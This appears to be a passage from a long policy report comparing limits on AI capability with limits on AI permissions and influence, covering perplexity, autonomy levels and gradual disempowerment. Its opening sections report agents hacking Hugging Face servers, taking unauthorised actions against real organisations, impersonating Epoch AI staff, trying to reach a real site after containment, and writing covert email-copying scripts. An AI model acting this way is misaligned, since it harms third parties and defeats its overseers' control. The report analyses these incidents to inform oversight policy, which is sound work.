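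The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. They exposed a limited amount of private data, but OpenAI said that customer data and services were not affected. They never found a general way to fool the scorer. The 700 agents clearly didn't have 700 times the power of one. Some of their coordination broke down into conflict, and METR can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

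These agents also probably had more than modest power. They had few permissions, but they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model, and OpenAI was testing both models' hacking skill. The incident is good evidence that tight permissions on each agent may fail when the models are highly capable. It provides much less evidence about what 700 weak models could do.

### What stopped the agents

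The attack faded on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the central coordinators that METR identified. The investigators don't know why the runs ended together, so nobody can rely on this as a safeguard. The agents had also learned little about the scorer, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI's oversight played no part, since the company detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. Hugging Face's ability to shut the agents out was a real limit on their power.

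But it protected only Hugging Face. Agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, which METR's investigation did not cover. The computer scientist Stuart Russell counts this as a significant loss of control. In a speech reported in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, he said the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, and similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

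On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In 10 of its 122 runs of one hacking challenge, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. This shows that an operator who is watching can stop agents quickly, but also that agents can act on the outside world before anyone notices.

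In October, a company called Trajectory Labs told agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find the official answers to mathematics problems that don't exist, and never to give up. About 40 agents sent 36,411 requests in three hours to the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes mathematics problems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Some of them impersonated Epoch's staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents got no private data. Trajectory Labs then moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but several agents kept looking for ways to reach the real one.

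Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all breached systems during tests by the same company, Irregular, which attributes the breaches to a single issue. If Irregular is right, the breaches should count as closer to one piece of evidence than four, and they show how one fault at a shared supplier can affect several developers at once.

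Two events from November support neither side. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI isn't sure why the agent wrote them. The US homeland security secretary passed on speculation that superintelligence might be behind failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration. Investigators traced the failures to ordinary technical problems, and officials have reported no evidence that AI was involved.

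Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and hides the important issues. The objection has some force, because testers had told many of these agents to hack something or to keep going at all costs. Because of those instructions, nobody should apply the figure of 10 runs in 122 to an agent that buys timber. But an agent that breaks into a company's servers still harms the company, even if it was only carrying its instructions too far.

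### Harms that need few actions

A system that can only write text has very few permissions, but it may still change what people think and do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) measured how well AI can do this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford.

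In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
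|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

To give the debaters the best chance, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a £1,000 prize. Before their second attempt, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised donations by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with an AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

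The AI's lead seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This limit removed the AI's advantage without reducing the model's knowledge, and a regulator could check it by measuring message length and response time. The drawback is that users would learn less from each message. They might also read fewer falsehoods, because messages with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate.

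Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas outside a study a persuader has to reach people and hold their attention for a quarter of an hour.

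Changing the minds of a whole electorate would take millions of conversations, so the argument that some harms need few actions fits better when the system has to persuade only one person, such as the clerk who approves the furniture maker's invoices or an engineer who can grant network access. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it, but they didn't test this. A stranger's opinion on a policy may be much easier to change than a clerk's decision to pay a supplier she has never heard of.

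In a clearer case, from biology, a model that only answers questions might help someone make a dangerous virus, which would then spread without further help. The largest public trial of such help gave a fairly reassuring result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

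Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect; two more completions would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to substantial help, but probably not with a tenfold increase.

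The UK institute's results are more worrying. The institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", which overstates the effect. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% in the AI group, or 2.7 times as many. The two results are compatible, because writing a workable plan is much easier than carrying it out. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if the hard part was handling the equipment.

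The trial's main weakness is that it used models from mid-2025, which often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Later models may make fewer of these mistakes, so the trial is poor evidence that today's models are safe. It is better evidence that high scores on written tests don't translate directly into success in a laboratory.

### From harm to catastrophe

Systems with few permissions can clearly do harm, but it doesn't follow that they can cause a catastrophe, such as the thousands of deaths that OpenAI counts as severe harm. For a small act to cause one, the damage usually has to keep growing afterward, and people have to fail to stop it in time.

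A pathogen or a self-copying program can spread without further effort from whoever released it, while the effect of persuasion shrinks unless someone repeats it. The claim that modest power is dangerous is therefore much stronger for a few particular skills than for AI in general. It gives little reason to fear a system that is good only at forecasting demand for oak.

In a September essay, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of the attack's investigators called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Both may be right. But Amodei is describing a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face, so his warning is a reason to slow the growth of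 capability, and only indirectly a reason to think that present levels are too high. His forecast also assumes that defenders won't improve enough in the meantime.

Taken literally, the claim that no amount of power is safe would also apply to people. An ordinary employee with a phone and some savings can commit fraud or recruit accomplices, and a trained biologist can do far more harm. Societies accept these risks because few people try, plans take time and the police can arrest whoever is responsible. AI weakens each of these protections to some extent. A developer can start tens of thousands of agents in a day, the agents can exchange thousands of messages an hour, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others. These differences are a good reason to give an AI agent less freedom than an employee with the same skills, but they don't show that no amount of freedom is safe.

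### How defences move the dangerous level

Power depends partly on the resistance a system meets, so the level at which it becomes dangerous depends on that resistance too. A self-copying program shows this most simply. The average number of new copies that each copy makes is:

attempts before someone removes it × share of machines that are vulnerable × success rate on those machines

The program spreads if the result is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The 5% and 81% success rates in this table come from Palisade's experiment. The other figures are assumptions, and the calculation treats every copy as equally skilled.

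| Success rate | Vulnerable machines | Attempts before removal | New copies per copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 5 | 200 | 2.0 | Spreads |
| 81% | 1 in 100 | 200 | 1.6 | Spreads |
| 81% | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.8 | Dies out |
| 81% | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 | Dies out |

Whether a given success rate is dangerous depends on how many machines are vulnerable and how quickly administrators remove the model. The weaker model spreads if a fifth of all machines are vulnerable. The stronger one dies out if administrators have fixed all but one in a thousand machines, or if they remove it twice as fast. A regulator who approved a model because it was in the last row would have to reconsider if someone discovered a flaw in software that most computers use.

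Defences can also improve if people have time. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of a new capability and when attackers can use it cheaply. Strong safeguards on the most advanced models lengthen this period, giving defenders more time to repair software or prepare for outbreaks. The buffer always ends because the cost of building a model with a given capability keeps falling. In late 2025, the institute estimated that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once a model's weights are public, users can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the developer can't take the model back.

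A few months may be enough time for a large bank to repair its systems, but far too little for a country to build vaccine factories. Defences also vary between targets. An agent that a bank can safely connect to its network may be dangerous at a furniture maker that hasn't updated its payroll software in six years.

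## Limiting what AI systems may do instead of how capable they are

If the same agent is safe at a bank but dangerous at a furniture maker with old payroll software, regulators could limit how each business uses the agent rather than its abilities. The bank could let it make payments, while the furniture maker could let it only read quotes. Supporters of this approach would restrict AI systems' permissions and influence, but let developers make them as capable as they can.

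### Capability without power

The best-known argument for this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

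A month later, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that more capable AI need not be more powerful. They define capability as a property of the system, and power as the ability to modify the environment, which depends on the surroundings people design for the system. They think Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two, because it includes both proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and ordering materials and directing experiments, which people would have to let the system do. Even a brilliant AI could not do a medical researcher's job unless people allowed it to run large experiments on patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't and won't allow that.

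*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government's authority as legitimate, not because he reasons better than everyone else.

When Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, they restated their thesis that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system, so that it can't overcome them by improving its own design. If the furniture maker's agent rewrote its code and became a better negotiator, the bank would still decline a $6,000 order. Similarly, circuit breakers on stock exchanges halt trading no matter how sophisticated a trading program is. Regulators tightened them after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

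AI Snake Oil lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical methods, which has been cited as evidence that institutions do hold AI back. Newer methods are harder to check. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use, partly because it had learned from records of whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

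This evidence shows that institutions are slow to adopt complex models for important decisions. It also shows that a simple model can greatly influence people's lives, and a limit on capability would not reduce that influence.

### The case against limiting capability

Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) challenged this view in May. Thompson accepted that AI would change jobs slowly but was much more worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and dangerous abilities that developers don't foresee. He thought these might justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some models. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, arguing that such restrictions would do harm and that other measures would work better.

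They compare limits on AI with limits on nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but researchers everywhere know how to build AI, and rivals can match a leading model within months. To keep a capability rare, a government would have to restrict openly available models, then customers' access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. Supporters of a limit on computation can answer that AI also needs something hard to get, advanced chips. That is a fair reply for the largest training runs, but it gets weaker each year as algorithms improve.

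Restrictions can also take tools away from defenders. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders know their own systems better than attackers do, so they have made these programs a standard part of security work. The US government risked taking a defensive tool away in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

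Narayanan has also argued, in slides for a World Bank conference, that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power and make society less resilient. If a country relied on restrictions alone, one discovery that made models cheaper to train could leave it unprepared. *AI is not normal technology* criticises Narayanan's view but accepts that his policy conclusions may be correct, though for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is abnormal, it is especially important not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

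Narayanan and Kapoor would invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of restricting models. They would pay people to report software flaws, use AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic biology. These measures increase the resistance an AI system meets and also work against attackers who don't use AI.

Their argument is stronger on what defences should eventually look like than on how to get through the next few years. They concede that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites when the internet was young, and that restricting advanced models might help in the short run. They also doubt that the US government is good at the patient coordination that resilience requires. A hospital that needs six months to repair its systems would benefit from a six-month restriction, even if the restriction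 couldn't last much longer.

### Self-improvement and the July attack

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI improved its own capabilities, because the obstacles to using it would remain. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if this happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote published on 13 July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. In August, he and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, according to AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*.

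This is a large exception, since Amodei wants his speed limit because he expects self-improvement soon. Narayanan and Kapoor favour early warning systems for self-improvement. If one of these gave a warning, their case for not limiting capability would be much weaker.

The keynote appeared six days before OpenAI noticed that its agents had been attacking Hugging Face. In 2025, the two had written that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such control is enough, and the attack supports the critics' view that control is harder than the two claimed. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart worked together. Better control might have stopped them, but OpenAI, a leading developer, wasn't monitoring the model responsible.

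Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments in which AI raised three times as much for charity as professional canvassers are some evidence against this prediction, though giving away a few pence is only slightly against a person's interests.

### Levels of autonomy

A rule about permissions needs a way to describe how much freedom an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so the same model could run at any level.

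| Level | The person's role | The furniture maker's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Compares quotes when the buyer asks, and she places the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the buyer, who can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Runs the purchase but asks the buyer which oak she prefers |
| 4 | Approver | Places orders and asks for a signature only on risky ones |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone while the buyer reads the log and can switch it off |

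A regulator could allow level 5 for ordering sandpaper but no higher than level 3 for running a chemical plant. Inspectors could check the level by looking at how the agent is set up, without estimating how intelligent it is.

An agent's level describes what a person is able to do, but the person may do much less in practice. If a level 4 agent sends its approver 400 requests in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If she approves them all unread, the agent is in effect working at level 5, despite her formal approval. A useful rule would therefore also limit how many requests one person may handle, or test approvers by including a few requests that they should refuse.

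### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research proposes regulating AI agents by how long they work unsupervised. Osogami argues that limits on training compute don't account for what agents gain from reasoning while in use, and that this later computation is hard to count because agents can store results, share them with one another and keep learning.

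He would count an agent's actions rather than measure its impact, because impact measures such as attainable utility preservation depend on observing the state of the world, which he considers impractical outside simple environments. An agent can always observe its own actions, and its developers know beforehand which kinds of action it can take.

He assumes that single actions are harmless in normal conditions, because developers can identify and remove the harmful ones, and that a few actions in a row are not much riskier. But nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions are safe when an agent has optimised them towards a goal, so he would prohibit sequences of that length. In the simplest version of his rule, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk, then sequences of T actions count as low-risk, and the agent may take T steps before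 a person must intervene. He extends the rule to sequences that closely resemble ones known to be safe.

It is hard to decide how much experience is enough to justify raising the limit. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions to order oak and has completed 1,000 orders without harm. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 orders. The firm would need about three million harmless orders to show that the rate is below one in a million, and only then could it allow a 21st action. A firm could collect enough evidence to rule out frequent small losses, but not a rare catastrophe.

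The count also has to cover groups of agents, since 700 agents with 100 actions each can take 70,000 between checks. The limit does not protect against a single action that developers failed to recognise as harmful, such as one persuasive message to the right engineer.

### Decisions reserved for people

Some decisions are so serious that a government may want a person to make them however well an AI performs. Nuclear launch is the clearest case. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. California applied the same idea to work in 2026 when it banned firing people by AI alone.

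Rules that limit what AI systems may do don't depend on measuring capability, and they won't go out of date when models improve. They also leave a person responsible for decisions. For example, a dismissed worker can ask a manager to explain the decision, and a court can question that manager under oath.

The weak point of California's ban is that it covers only decisions software makes "alone". Suppose that software ranks a warehouse's staff, recommends ten dismissals and drafts the letters, and a manager signs all ten in a minute. A person has taken part, but the software has in effect made the decision. The same could happen with nuclear weapons if a president had six minutes to decide and relied on an AI system's warning of an attack. To make the decision, a person needs time, some information that didn't come from the AI, and the freedom to refuse without being punished. The last is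 the easiest to overlook, but a manager whose bonus depends on following the software's advice is a weak check on it.

### Limits on reach

Regulators can also consider how many people a system affects. The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk based on other criteria in an annex. Most concern the model itself, including its size and test results, but two concern its reach. One is the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

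The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, sets a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU for designating a service as "very large". On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in this group and had reported 159 million monthly users, about 3.5 times the threshold, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

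It had been unclear whether the EU's Digital Services Act covered chatbots. In February, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) described the legal question as whether a service that writes its own answers, instead of listing links, is a search engine. The Commission decided that ChatGPT is one because it responds to users' questions and can search the web to do so, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. OpenAI has four months to comply or risk fines of up to 6% of its annual global turnover. Its new duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) explains. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect that many questions about what the designation means will be answered only as the Commission supervises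 the service.

Crossing either threshold triggers duties for the company. The law doesn't cap ChatGPT's influence, since it allows ChatGPT to gain another 100 million European users if OpenAI meets those duties. The thresholds are easy to apply, but PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission's designations rest on figures the companies themselves declared.

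The number of users is also a rough measure of influence. A chatbot that 45 million people ask for recipes would cross the threshold. A model with only 20 business customers would fall far below the threshold of 10,000 in the AI Act's annex, even if those 20 were every lender in a country.

### Twenty lenders and one model

Suppose a country caps influence by allowing each AI lending system to make at most 5% of loan decisions. The country has 20 lenders of equal size, each with its own system, and together they receive a million applications a year. Each system decides 50,000 of them, or 5%, so every lender obeys the law. But all 20 systems run on the same model, with the same applicant data and pass mark, so one model makes all million decisions.

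The effect on borrowers can be large even if the model is no less accurate than any other. Suppose 100,000 of the applicants are creditworthy, the model wrongly refuses 10% of them, and anyone refused tries another lender. The table compares this with 20 models that have the same error rate but make unrelated mistakes.

| Sound applicants still without a loan | 20 unrelated models | One shared model |
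|---|---|---|
| After one lender | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After two lenders | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| After three lenders | 100 | 10,000 |

A regulator who tested each system separately would find the same 10% error rate in both cases and miss the harm, which comes from losing the second chance. The shared model also gives its developer influence that no lender has. If an update makes the model slightly more cautious, all 20 lenders tighten credit on the same day.

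Counting decisions by model instead of by lending system would put the shared model at 100% of the market, well over the limit. However, the regulator would then have to decide when two models are the same. One lender might retrain the shared model a little on its own customers, and another might use a smaller model trained on the shared model's answers. The models' mistakes would still overlap. It may be better to measure that overlap directly, by sending the same test applications to every lender and counting how often they all reject the same creditworthy applicant.

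Reserving the decision for people might not help either. If each lender employed an officer who confirmed whatever the model recommended, the model would still determine who got a loan, even though officially a person made every decision.

### Gradual disempowerment

The objection extends well beyond lending. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future by handing over influence bit by bit, for good reasons each time, even if no AI system seized power or broke a rule.

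The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers with wages to spend. This gives people some influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people, and those that don't are at a disadvantage to competitors that do. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them.

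The changes can reinforce each other. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour AI, and citizens who rely on AI for news and advice may be less able to notice or object. By the time people want to reverse the changes, they may lack the money, skills or political influence to do so.

A limit on each step may not be enough. If people handed 5% of their remaining important decisions to AI systems each year, they would make 36% of the original decisions after 20 years and 10% after 45. No single year would look like a takeover, and a law that allowed a 5% change per year would permit the whole process.

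The idea has reached the industry too. In November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, Common Dreams reported. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang hadn't suggested what to do instead. Fithian proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models.

### Can limits on influence prevent it?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades and think an increasing share of people's work will consist of controlling it. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan said people have a lot of collective control over how AI changes professions, the economy and democracy. Slow change gives them more chances to object, but the process Kulveit and colleagues describe is also slow, so someone would still have to notice its cumulative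 effect and be able to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that US air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century. Institutions that take this long to adopt new technology may take just as long to remove a harmful system.

The objection applies only to limits on individual systems. A government could also cap AI's total share of decisions in a sector. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI's autonomy in some areas. A cap on capability wouldn't be a substitute, because a model needs only modest skill to take over lending. If institutions already use decades-old statistics to predict who will commit a crime, influence can pass to software that isn't very capable.

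Whether a handover is bad also depends on who held the influence before. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society from the loss of democratic control. If AI replaced 20 prejudiced loan officers, the officers would lose influence, but many borrowers might gain power over their lives. The borrowers could still lose out later if nobody could correct the model.

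Limits on influence also have to withstand pressure from people who would benefit from removing them. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a well-known scenario in which the United States and China set up special economic zones where some of the usual obstacles to AI don't apply. A government could lift a lending cap in the same way if banks persuaded it that foreign rivals were lending faster.

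The handover stays reversible only if people can still do the work. The country in the example could require its lenders to decide a random 5% of applications without the model. At half an hour each, those 50,000 applications would take 25,000 hours a year, the work of about 14 full-time staff across all 20 lenders. These staff would keep the skill of judging loans, and the regulator could compare their decisions with the model's.

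## Whether capability can be measured well enough to set a limit

Capability is harder to measure than the number of loan applications a model decides, which a regulator can simply count. Limiting it requires a number that inspectors can agree on and that gives a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Training compute is easy to count in advance, but the same amount produces a more capable model every year. The main alternatives are perplexity and tests of how well a model does particular tasks.

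### How perplexity works

When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Perplexity depends on how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the formula, which for a text of t tokens is:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

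Suppose the furniture maker's stock report ends with "order more oak", and each word is one token. A model gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08.
2. Their average is −1.39. Without the minus sign, this is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss.
3. The exponential of 1.39 is 4, which is the perplexity.

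A perplexity of 4 means the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that was always certain and always right would have a perplexity of 1.

### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. His post, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, divides model development into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers then use methods such as prompting and reinforcement learning to bring out abilities already latent in the model. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, so he wants to measure that stage.

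He also thinks task tests stop being useful too quickly. Most of today's tests would have been useless for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had nearly reached the top scores on the tests researchers used in GPT-2's time. OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout, on text it keeps out of the training data. The current test text is a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

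| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | New abilities, as yet unknown |

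OpenAI reported the log-perplexities, which are approximate. The conversions assume natural logarithms, the usual choice for cross-entropy loss. With base-2 logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 instead of 2.69, but the models would stay in the same order.

Small differences in log-perplexity add up because they apply to every token. GPT-4's log-perplexity is 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, so GPT-4 assigns 1,000 tokens of typical test text a probability about 5.5 × 10³⁴ times as high as GPT-3.5 does. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would raise the probability by the same factor.

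Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow. PYMNTS points out in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that he didn't specify the first limit or a date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that he also didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

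Pachocki's sense of urgency comes from AI progress in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to the model at 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks research on pretraining could see a similar burst as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

The mathematics story shows that abilities can arrive suddenly, but it is weaker evidence that lower perplexity caused the jump. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the measure but asks how much of the correlation exists only because everything about AI models improves over time. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data.

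### What perplexity misses

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses: companies test on different texts, the score doesn't correspond to any useful task, it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

A model that reasons step by step before it answers can do far more, but its perplexity stays the same, which is a serious problem for a limit based on perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. If governments had set a limit in 2023 a little below GPT-4's score, they might have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more useful GPT-5.2.

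Pachocki could reply that reasoning only brings out what pretraining put there, so perplexity still determines how far a model can eventually go. That may be true. But if models improved for three years while perplexity stayed roughly the same, a regulator who knows a new model's perplexity knows little about what the model will do after another year of development.

Perplexity is not linked to particular tasks, partly because it is an average over all the test text. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that a model can do very badly in a few subjects while its overall perplexity looks reasonable. An average can also hide a large gain in one subject, which is more worrying for safety. Suppose that 1% of the test text concerns software flaws, and a new model's log-perplexity on that part improves from 1.5 to 0.5. This improves the overall score by only 0.01, an eighth of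 the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the model may have become much better at hacking.

Perplexity can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose one model always gives the right word a probability of 60%. Its most likely word is always right, and its perplexity is 1.67. A second model gives the right word 99% nine times out of ten, but on the tenth it gives the right word 1% and a wrong word nearly all the rest. Its perplexity is lower, at 1.60, so it looks better even though its most likely word is wrong a tenth of the time.

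Researchers at Google DeepMind had already made this point in January, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes. They proved that a model can have very low perplexity on a text that it predicts incorrectly, and that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. These exceptions don't refute Pachocki's plan, because he relies on a broad pattern over several generations of models. But a regulator could not use a small difference in perplexity to decide which of two models is more dangerous.

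Limits are hard to space because some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and that floor is unknown. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement removes only 17%. Pachocki expects smaller gains to mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equally spaced limits might allow ever larger steps in capability.

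### What outside checking would need

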